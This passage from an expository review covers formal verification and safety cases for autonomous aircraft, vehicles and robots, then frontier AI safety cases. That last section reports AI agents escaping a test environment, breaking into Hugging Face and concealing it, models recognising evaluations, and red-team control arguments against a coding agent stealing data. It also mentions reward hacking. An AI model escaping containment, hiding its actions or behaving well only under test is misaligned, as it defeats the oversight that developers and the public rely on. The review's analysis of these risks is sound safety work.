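If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the car would also leave when it held only one of the beliefs, and the checker would report the error.

Suppose that mud on the radar makes it report a gap of 17 metres when the real gap is 5. The abstraction engine adds "the gap is safe" to the agent's beliefs, and the agent, which has permission to leave, does so. At 25 metres per second, the driver is only a fifth of a second behind the vehicle in front when taking control. Every row of the table and the proof are still correct, because neither the table nor the proof includes the real gap.

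A claim about the real gap needs another premise, that the belief is always true:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathrm{B}\,\textit{gap} \rightarrow \textit{gap}).$$

Together the two formulas imply that the car leaves only when the gap is safe. But engineers have to support the premise about the radar with tests, which normally yield an error rate rather than certainty. If the radar wrongly reports a safe gap in one out of 10,000 departures, that departure will be unsafe even though the program is correct.

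### Aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Pilots already have a written specification, the Rules of the Air. In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues tested an agent against three of these rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Under these rules, an aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and never taxi without permission. The researchers chose the two turning rules partly because they can conflict.

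They first wrote the controller as a simple process for SPIN, a standard model checker, which checked each rule in milliseconds. They then wrote it as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which AJPF took minutes or hours to check. AJPF found an error they had planted. The error removed the priority of avoiding a collision over following the route, so the agent began turning right to avoid the other aircraft and then turned left again.

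A good pilot sometimes breaks a rule to stay safe. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn would lead towards it. Webster and colleagues added plans that make the agent turn left in this case. This broke the original rule, so they rewrote the rule's formula to take account of the other aircraft's apparent intention, and the agent passed. The researchers had to judge whether the exception was justified, because the checker could not.

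In a larger study in 2014, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues specified 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot, which the rules may not mention. Three collision-avoidance rules became the same formula: if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula sets no deadline and does not mention turning right. The route planner is responsible for the turn, and the proof assumes that the planner, sensors and flight controls work.

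The study also found a real bug. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in each flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route that it could not complete. The bug had not appeared in simulated flights because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. AJPF reported the bug in under six minutes. After the researchers fixed it, AJPF took almost two hours to prove that the agent always eventually deletes old readings.

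Checking a rule that contains a distance requires a model of physical space. For the rule against flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, Webster and colleagues modelled a single head-on encounter and varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The rule held at every range. However, at the longest range the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model and only 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator, partly because the model let the unmanned aircraft turn instantly. Adding a realistic turning rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, which was still higher than the simulator's, though both were well above 500 feet.

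More realistic models can also hide errors. If no aircraft in the model approaches head-on, the checker never reaches the part of the program that handles that case. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

Three rules, or even 23 properties, cover only a small part of what a pilot must know. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and some passages can reasonably be read in more than one way. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that translating all the rules into logic would not be practical.

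### Platoons and timed automata

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) describes how a vehicle joins the middle of a platoon. The vehicle sends a request to the leader, which instructs the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres. When the gap is ready, the leader sends its agreement. The joining driver then changes lane, automatic speed control closes the distance, and automatic steering starts once the vehicle in front is less than 20 metres away.

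AJPF proved that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. Checking one agent took around 12 hours, because AJPF explores all combinations of beliefs and messages. It could not check a whole platoon or represent time.

Kamali and colleagues therefore built a second model by hand out of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. This model covered a leader and three followers but left out the agents' internal reasoning. A different model checker, Uppaal, verified the model's properties in less than three seconds. One of these properties is that joining always takes between 50 and 90 seconds if vehicles adjust their spacing on time.

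They then proved that the results can be combined. The AJPF checks allowed messages to arrive at any moment, so their results cover all the timings in the Uppaal model. The Uppaal model needs to include only the messages and commands each agent sends, because the agent's internal reasoning takes almost no time. The argument works only if no requirement mixes beliefs with deadlines, as "the car believes within five seconds that it has permission" would. The handmade model must also match the code, so the researchers derived formulas from the model and checked them on the agent program.

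The verified agent lacked the procedures for delayed communications, which include breaking up the platoon if the delay lasts too long. This is a serious omission for vehicles that travel five metres apart and coordinate by radio. When the researchers added these procedures, AJPF could not verify any property. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added separate proofs about the vehicles' positions.

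### Ethical choices

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent for situations where every available plan breaks a rule. The agent ranks its plans according to an ethical policy, and they proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

An unmanned aircraft running out of fuel might have to land either on a busy road or in a field with a power line. If its policy ranks harm to people as worse than damage to property, an agent verified to follow that policy will choose the field. It will make the same choice if its camera misses a person standing there, and the proof will still be valid. The proof would also be valid if someone had reversed the ranking by mistake, and the agent would then reliably choose the road.

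*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies verification to a consequence engine, a component developed by Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and colleagues. The engine simulates the outcome of each possible action, and a set of ethical rules then determines which action the robot takes. A proof about that choice depends on how accurately the engine predicts what people will do.

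It is also unclear what to prove about such agents beyond that they obey a given policy. Dennis and Fisher discuss this question in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), with examples including a smart home, a robot that sees a person approaching a hazard, and an aircraft low on fuel.

### Robots in nuclear sites

Robots can inspect parts of nuclear sites that are too dangerous for people. These sites suit formal verification because engineers know the building and can list the main hazards. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) fitted a small four-wheeled inspection robot with two separate systems. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, using probabilistic methods that sometimes produce unsafe movements. A verified Gwendolen agent monitors the distance sensor and stops the robot if the sensor detects an obstacle within five centimetres.

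Benjumea and colleagues wrote this requirement in structured English, which a tool translated into temporal logic. They used AJPF to check the agent and the verification language Dafny to check the code that connects the agent to the robot. They then tested the complete system in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory. They did not verify the sensor processing or the software that carries messages between components.

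The agent resembles the shield in reinforcement learning, but it does not look ahead. Even if it issues its command at the right moment, the robot could still hit the obstacle, depending on its speed and brakes. At half a metre per second, a robot covers five centimetres in a tenth of a second. To rule out a collision, engineers would have to calculate the stopping distance and build it into the rule.

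### Reactions, rules and principles

These studies deal with different kinds of decision, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) sorts into three layers.

| Layer | What it does | Aircraft example | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Makes fast, continuous adjustments | Autopilot | Control theory, testing |
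| Rules | Follows written rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Model checking of the agent |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules run out or should give way | Airmanship | Proofs about explicit priorities, test scenarios |

The separation lets engineers prove that a system follows the rules in normal situations, then examine the exceptions separately. Fisher and colleagues describe a failing aircraft that can either enter a forbidden but empty area or crash where people live. It should enter the area and tell air traffic control.

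One proposal is to derive the requirements from the licences that people need for the same job. An examiner can test a pilot's knowledge with a written paper, but software could store the answers without being able to apply them, so it has to be checked with scenarios or proofs. Licensing also assumes things that nobody tests, such as that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and wants to avoid crashing. Someone has to write these assumptions down as requirements for software.

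An automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict between aircraft by grounding them all, so its specification must also require a minimum level of traffic.

The framework is much easier to apply to rules than to principles. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues considered it impossible to turn existing written standards directly into formal specifications, and a recommendation such as "be transparent" was even harder to formalise.

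### Simulation, experiment and monitoring

At Bristol, Kerstin Eder's group started from testing rather than proof. One of its main examples is a robot that hands an object to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and pull on the object show that they are ready. The group adapted a method from microchip design, in which a program generates many different tests and records which situations the tests have not yet covered. The robot's real code runs against a simulated person. Random actions by that person rarely produce a successful handover, so in some tests a belief-desire-intention agent chooses the actions.

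*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) combines this kind of testing with formal verification and experiments on a real robot, BERT 2. Proof covers every case in a simplified model, simulation runs the real code in more realistic surroundings, and experiments include real sensors and people. If the methods give different results for a requirement, the model may be missing a delay or the simulated person may be behaving oddly, and the engineers can correct the mistake and repeat the checks. Matching results increase confidence, but less so if all three methods depend on the same wrong assumption.

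Run-time monitoring continues the checking after deployment. A monitor reads the messages between a robot's components and raises an alarm if they violate a formula. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) uses the example of a simulated nuclear inspection rover that must return to the entrance for decontamination if it detects too much radiation. A monitor does not need a model of the whole building, but it may detect a violation only after it has happened. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes translating the agent into a PRISM model, which the agent can query during a mission to compare the likely results of its choices before acting.

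York's RoboStar group, led by Ana Cavalcanti, works on turning robot designs into mathematical models. Engineers often sketch a robot's controller as a diagram of states and arrows, which readers may interpret differently. RoboStar's notation, RoboChart, gives each diagram an exact meaning in Hoare's CSP, so tools can generate the model automatically. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses RoboChart for the logic of a radiation inspection robot's three modes and PRISM to estimate how likely its mission is to succeed. The robot patrols normally, slows down when radiation rises, and in an emergency stops and waits for someone to retrieve it.

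### Driving and offshore robots in Scotland

The platoon vehicles transmitted their intentions to each other, but a car in a city has to infer what other drivers intend. In 2021 Stefano Albrecht, Subramanian Ramamoorthy and colleagues at Edinburgh and the company Five published IGP2, a system that does this by assuming drivers choose reasonably efficient routes. For each exit a driver might be heading for, it calculates how much time or comfort they would already have sacrificed.

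Suppose a car slows down before a junction. If the driver means to go straight on, slowing down has wasted three seconds, but if the driver means to turn left, it has wasted only 0.2. With a simple scoring rule in which each exit's likelihood is $e^{-\text{seconds wasted}}$, and with both exits equally likely beforehand, the probability of a left turn is

$$\frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.94.$$

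The system then simulates its own possible manoeuvres against these predictions and chooses the best. An engineer can trace a decision back to a reason, such as "the other car would not have slowed down if it were going straight on". This makes errors easier to find, but it does not prove that the prediction is right, since a lost driver may slow down and still go straight on.

Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh also led the ORCA Hub, a publicly funded programme on robots that inspect and maintain offshore energy equipment. These robots wear out, and the sea around them changes, so evidence collected before a mission may no longer apply. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a paper by Fisher, Collins and colleagues at Liverpool and Heriot-Watt, proposes that a machine should keep checking whether it still meets the conditions of its approval. In 2019 Xingyu Zhao of Heriot-Watt and colleagues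 published a method for updating a probabilistic model before and during missions, using cautious estimates when data are scarce. They demonstrated it on data from real underwater vehicles.

### When the decision-maker is a neural network

AJPF cannot check a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, because the network has no list of beliefs or plans. Several recent driving systems, including one from the London company Wayve, rely on such networks.

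One solution is to put a verified agent in charge of stopping the network. The Safe-ROS design allows a neural network to do the routine driving, although the trial used conventional navigation software. The approach works if the agent can detect the hazard with its own sensors and has a safe action available. Stopping is usually safe for a slow inspection robot, but it can cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway. If the agent relies on the network's interpretation of the camera images, a single mistake can make both fail.

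PILOT, a 2021 system from Edinburgh researchers and the company Five, is designed to correct a network's plan instead of blocking it. The network proposes a path, and an optimisation program adjusts it to meet explicit limits, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. In simulation, PILOT was about seven times faster than the full planner that its network had learned to imitate. The limits apply to the predicted positions of other vehicles, so a bad prediction can still make the path unsafe.

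GRIT, another Edinburgh system from 2021, uses learned decision trees to predict where other cars are going. A tree is a finite set of if-then rules, so a constraint solver can check whether a property holds for every possible input. GRIT's accuracy was comparable to deep-learning methods on the same data. But it starts from measured positions and speeds, so a separate system has to extract those from the camera images.

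Neural network verifiers can check some decisions directly, such as those of the ACAS Xu networks, but specifying every image in which the gap is unsafe is much harder. Researchers can train a small classifier to estimate from a network's internal values whether the network represents the gap as safe, but the estimate may be wrong, and the network may not use that information when it chooses an action. In a Gwendolen agent, the code specifies which beliefs the agent must have before it acts.

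## Certification and safety cases

Before a delivery robot operates among pedestrians, someone has to decide whether its verified decision-making program, learned camera system and brakes together make it safe enough. Verification answers only part of this question, because it compares a component or a model with a specification. Assurance is the wider work of giving people good reason to trust the machine. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. Certification is an official decision, which Fisher and colleagues define as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. They call it a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A regulator can certify a machine without formal proofs or reject one that has many.

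British offshore operators have had to submit a safety case to their regulator since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. The nuclear industry already worked in a similar way. The operator must argue that the installation is safe, rather than show that it has every feature on an official list. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

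### A pedestrian detector in a delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a university campus at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs 1.5 metres to react and stop after its camera system detects a person. The engineers therefore want the detector to report anyone in the robot's path by the time they are 3 metres away. Part of the safety case might look like this.

| Element | Content |
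|---|---|
| Main claim | The robot stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path |
| Context | Paved routes on one campus, in daylight, without snow, at up to 1.5 m/s |
| Assumption | The brakes work and maintenance staff keep the camera aligned |
| Argument | The claim holds if the detector reports the person, keeps doing so when the image varies slightly, and the program then orders a stop |
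| Claim A | The detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 at 3 metres |
| Evidence for A | 3,000 varied test approaches without a miss |
| Claim B | Small changes in brightness do not make the detector miss a person |
| Evidence for B | A neural network verifier's proofs for 500 test images |
| Claim C | The program always orders a stop when it believes a person is ahead |
| Evidence for C | A model checker's proof about the program |

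Engineers usually draw the argument in a safety case as a tree. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly, John McDermid and colleagues developed at York in the 1990s.

The proof for claim C covers the whole claim, but the proofs for claim B cover only small changes to 500 images. The engineers can either narrow claim B or add tests in other conditions, such as rain, and argue that the 500 images are typical.

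A reviewer should also look for ways the main claim could be false even if A, B and C are all true. For example, a child could run out one metre ahead of the robot, which needs 1.5 metres to stop. The engineers would then have to either lower the robot's speed or withdraw the claim and argue that a collision at walking pace is an acceptable risk.

Claim A is too weak by itself. A robot that encounters 200 people in its path each day would miss one every five days. The engineers might add a separate proximity sensor that also misses one person in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters, or about once in 14 years for each robot. But heavy rain could blind both at once, so the safety case needs evidence that they fail independently before anyone multiplies the two figures.

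### What failure-free testing can show

The 3,000 approaches in the table come from a short calculation. If the detector misses each person with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ trials without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the engineers need so many trials that a detector with rate $p$ would pass them all at most one time in 20:

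$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 approaches |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The middle row is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover the 300 million miles required. The American company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That would fall just short of the requirement even if none of the crashes were fatal, and one fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million miles. Less serious crashes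 are far more common, so a company can gather useful evidence about them much sooner.

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. A year without failure therefore supports confidence in roughly the next year of operation, but provides almost no evidence about the next hundred thousand years. They also considered other evidence, including good development practice and proof, and concluded that none of it could justify a figure as extreme as one in a billion.

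The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. A detector that passed 3,000 approaches in June may do worse in October, when the sun is lower. Strictly, the count restarts with every software update, and driverless-car makers update their software often.

A proof can reduce the amount of testing, even if nobody is completely sure that it applies. Suppose a proof leaves the engineers 90 per cent confident that a program never ignores a detected person. The other 10 per cent allows for a mistake in the specification, the model or the verifier. If the program does have the fault, suppose it shows up once in 1,000 approaches. After 1,000 clean approaches, the probability that the fault exists is

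$$\frac{0.1\times0.999^{1000}}{0.9+0.1\times0.999^{1000}} \approx 0.039.$$

Engineers who had no proof and started at even odds would still be at 27 per cent after the same tests, and would need about 3,200 approaches to reach 3.9 per cent. Littlewood and John Rushby, of the American institute SRI, developed this idea in 2012 for systems with one part simple enough to be "possibly perfect". The difficulty is justifying the 90 per cent, which is a judgement about people and tools as much as mathematics.

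### AMLAS, stage by stage

For a learned component, the engineers also have to explain where its behaviour came from, since nobody programmed it directly. York's method for doing this, AMLAS, came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million partnership between the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds research on engineering safety. The programme began in 2018 and paid for guidance and for demonstration projects in several industries. A Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York has since taken over its work. Each of the six stages of AMLAS produces documents and part of the safety argument, and a problem at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one.

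In the scoping stage, developers start from the hazards of the whole machine and work out what the learned component must do to control them. In the delivery robot, the component must report people at 3 metres. The argument rests on the assumption that this requirement is right, which the safety case for the whole robot has to justify. The requirement can be less strict if the robot has an independent backup sensor or a human supervisor.

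In the requirements stage, the engineers translate this into something they can measure on a neural network. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that has to identify pedestrians near a crossing 50 metres ahead. The requirements include finding any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing them within five pixels of their true position, whatever their pose. Averages can mislead because some errors have worse consequences than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they can write down, and consider a complete set of concrete requirements very hard to formalise in an open environment.

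At the data stage, engineers check whether the examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures taken from a drone would be irrelevant to a robot whose camera is at knee height, and a data set without dusk would be incomplete if the robot works at dusk. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind system for predicting acute kidney injury, 93.6 per cent of whose training data came from men. The way examples are labelled also matters. In one study of eye disease, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements over labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. The engineers divide the data into sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification, and keep the verification set away from the developers.

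During the learning stage, the developers record why they chose their type of model and how they set its parameters. They often have to trade one kind of error for another. For example, a detector that stops the robot at every shadow rarely misses a person, but it makes the robot's deliveries late.

Formal methods come in at the verification stage, where people sufficiently independent of the developers must check every safety requirement by testing, proof or both. If they use proof, they must document why the formula adequately represents the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues consider a bound on pixel changes valuable only if someone can translate it into terms relevant to the machine's behaviour, such as steering angles. A valid proof of local robustness may therefore add nothing to a safety case if nobody can connect it to a hazard.

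In the deployment stage, developers install the model on the robot and test the two together, because a detector that is accurate on a workstation may be too slow on the robot's own computer.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole AMLAS process, which calls for 34 items of safety evidence, to a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk; regulators or experts in the field have to set it. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages for reinforcement learning, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and minimise its time in unsafe zones.

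### Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe and had left many other hazards unresolved. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some thirty years, and they saw their task as documenting that.

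Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She preferred that engineers search for ways a system could cause harm, as in hazard analysis, and pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind writers to look for risks. Other researchers have changed the safety argument itself. Assurance 2.0, developed by Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City, requires writers to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For a delivery robot, one defeater is a child running out in front of it. AMLAS marks the points in its argument where engineers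 must separately justify their confidence in the data and the training.

These changes help only if someone competent and independent reads the case and can reject it. Box-ticking is at least as easy under a prescriptive standard, so Leveson's criticism better supports changing who writes and reviews safety cases than abandoning them.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Driverless cars are the first machine-learning systems for which Britain has written a full approval process into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister assesses this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in city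 centres. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and the minister can suspend the authorisation if the vehicle commits an infraction or no longer passes the test.

The minister must judge safety by a statement of principles that Parliament has approved. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The standard is deliberately higher than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are tired, distracted or drunk.

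The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains ten draft principles. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It faced the problem that Littlewood and Strigini described: trials in Britain are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

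Officials will look for careful and competent behaviour in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. The draft assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will have accidents no more often than careful drivers do. This is reasonable for people, because an examiner can infer a lot about how someone drives from watching them on an ordinary day. It is less reasonable for a neural network, which might drive faultlessly for hours and then fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The government acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. It cites research by Waymo that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but notes that these results may not carry over to other companies or to Britain.

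Formal verification could support some of the principles more easily than others. Engineers can write parts of the Highway Code as formulas and check a decision-making program against them, as Webster and colleagues did with the Rules of the Air. They can also prove that a program hands over control or stops when its information indicates that it has left its permitted area. Consideration for cyclists is harder to verify because nobody has expressed it as a formula. The consultation also describes a draft United Nations regulation that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. If countries adopted it, the government expected it to come into force in early 2027.

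As of early December 2026, no vehicle has authorisation under the Act, because the minister cannot authorise any until the principles take effect. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would put the principles to a vote in 2027. Full implementation is planned for the second half of that year, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles*.

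In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services under a scheme that began in May 2026. In London they also need Transport for London's consent. Several companies were testing there in October, but the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no driverless passenger service had started in Europe. The committee was not convinced that safety records from American cities would apply to London's streets. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports another concern about the context of safety claims. The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft principles set no standard of competence for the technicians who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles. If a technician leaves a camera pointing slightly too high, evidence gathered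 with a properly aligned camera no longer applies.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 AI safety researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Safety Cases* (2024) divides the arguments a developer can make into four groups: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it would not try, or, for very advanced systems, that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. It scores sixteen example arguments from these groups on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. Arguments based on monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, and testing safety methods on specially built models score best overall, but none of the sixteen gets full marks on all three scales.

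The UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, made these ideas more concrete. In November 2024 its researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for arguing that a model cannot give cyber attackers much help. The developer lists the ways in which a model could help, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. The argument depends on how well the tasks represent real attacks, and a model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools.

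An argument from inability also stops being valid as models improve. Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety* how, in summer 2026, agents based on an OpenAI model escaped from their test environment, reached the internet, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. A developer could hardly claim that such a model is incapable of a cyber attack. The escape also undermined the assumption behind many safety tests that the test environment will contain the model.

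Institute researchers and their collaborators have also sketched arguments for more capable models. One, from January 2025, concerns a coding agent that might try to steal data from the company using it. A team makes the model attack as cleverly as it can and measures how often the safeguards catch it. Another, from May 2025, is an argument that a model would behave honestly because its developers had trained it through debate, in which two copies of the model criticise each other's answers before a judge. The researchers describe several of the research problems this argument depends on as unsolved, so it shows what a developer would need to prove but does not yet clear any model for use.

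The table compares the delivery robot with a frontier model that a company releases to the public.

| | Delivery robot | Publicly released frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Carrying parcels | Almost anything users ask for |
| Environment | Mapped campus routes | Any computer, software or organisation that users connect it to |
| Main hazards | Collisions and falls | An open list, including misuse and deliberate evasion of safeguards |
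| Best evidence | Tests and proofs for a known setting | Capability tests, attack exercises and monitoring |
| What ends the argument's validity | A new route, a new season, an update | New tools or prompting methods, even if the model is unchanged |

Developers of frontier models adopted the division into claims, arguments and evidence, and the principle that the company must make the case. They could not adopt the stated use and environment, which limit what engineers have to prove in a conventional safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of argument that people use instead, including arguments that a system is safe because of how it compares with another. For example, a developer might argue that a new model adds little risk to that already posed by existing models. This can be true of every model in a long series while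 the total risk keeps growing.

Testing also provides weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test. The $3/p$ rule assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. A campus pedestrian detector cannot treat a test differently from a delivery, but Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, then 3,000 clean trials, or even 3 million, show only how it behaves in tests. The January 2025 sketch addresses this by having the team make the model attack. The result then depends on the team's ability to make the model attack as well as it could by itself, rather than on the model's willingness to misbehave.

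York's safety researchers responded in March 2025 with *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins, McDermid and colleagues. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the social and technical arguments, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. The argument has layers for the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, and the AI component. For conventional machine learning, AMLAS supplies the argument for the AI component. For a general-purpose model, the developer must also address dangerous capabilities that nobody specified.

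Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Under the York approach, the hospital starts with a possible harm, such as a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy, and asks who would notice. It can then test the model on real notes, show allergies in a separate field that the model cannot alter, and measure how often doctors check the original. The resulting safety case includes most of the context that a general argument about the model lacks, but it cannot cover someone who uses the same model at home to plan a cyber attack, or the developer's own use of it before release. The hospital's safety case therefore addresses different risks from the developer's, and the hospital will usually have to rely on the developer for facts about the model that it cannot check.

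Some safety researchers doubt that developers can yet write an honest safety case for their strongest models. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that companies should instead publish their best estimate of the danger. A company that must conclude that its model is safe has a reason to stretch the evidence. Haddon-Cave preferred "risk cases" for the same reason in 2009. The safety case method was still in dispute in March 2026, when *Clear, Compelling Arguments* set out to rethink its foundations.

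British law does not require either document from a frontier developer, although an offshore operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. According to Rough, the government had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by October 2026, and relied on measures such as the institute's tests before and after release.

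## How far the two fields were apart, and the institutional reasons

By 2025, safety engineers at York and researchers at the AI Security Institute were both working on how to write a safety case for a general-purpose model. On the usual account, British verification and alignment research had been separate for most of the previous two decades. That could mean that researchers in each field did not read the other's work, that nobody worked in both, or that they studied different problems.

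A fair test of how far apart the two fields were starts around 2016, because verification researchers had little alignment work to engage with in earlier years. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, credit a 2014 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, with introducing the concept of alignment for AI systems. Before that agenda, only a few philosophers and theorists worked on the subject, some of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005.

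### What each side cited

Much of alignment's early technical agenda comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (side effects). If it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that were harmless in the office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

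None of the paper's 170 references comes from the British verification groups. Amodei and colleagues do praise the work, done largely by a group at Carnegie Mellon University, to formally verify the American aircraft collision avoidance system. But they add that such research has not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

That was fair for neural networks in June 2016, since the Oxford verifier DLV only came out four months later. It was less fair for planning, because reinforcement learning researchers usually describe their problems as Markov decision processes, which PRISM had been checking for about fifteen years. Amodei and colleagues did cite Cambridge work on uncertainty in neural networks and a paper from Imperial's computing department on Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities, which are closely related to PRISM's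 interval models. One of the six authors, Jacob Steinhardt, had also published a verification paper in 2012 that used supermartingales to bound the chance that a noisy machine leaves a safe region.

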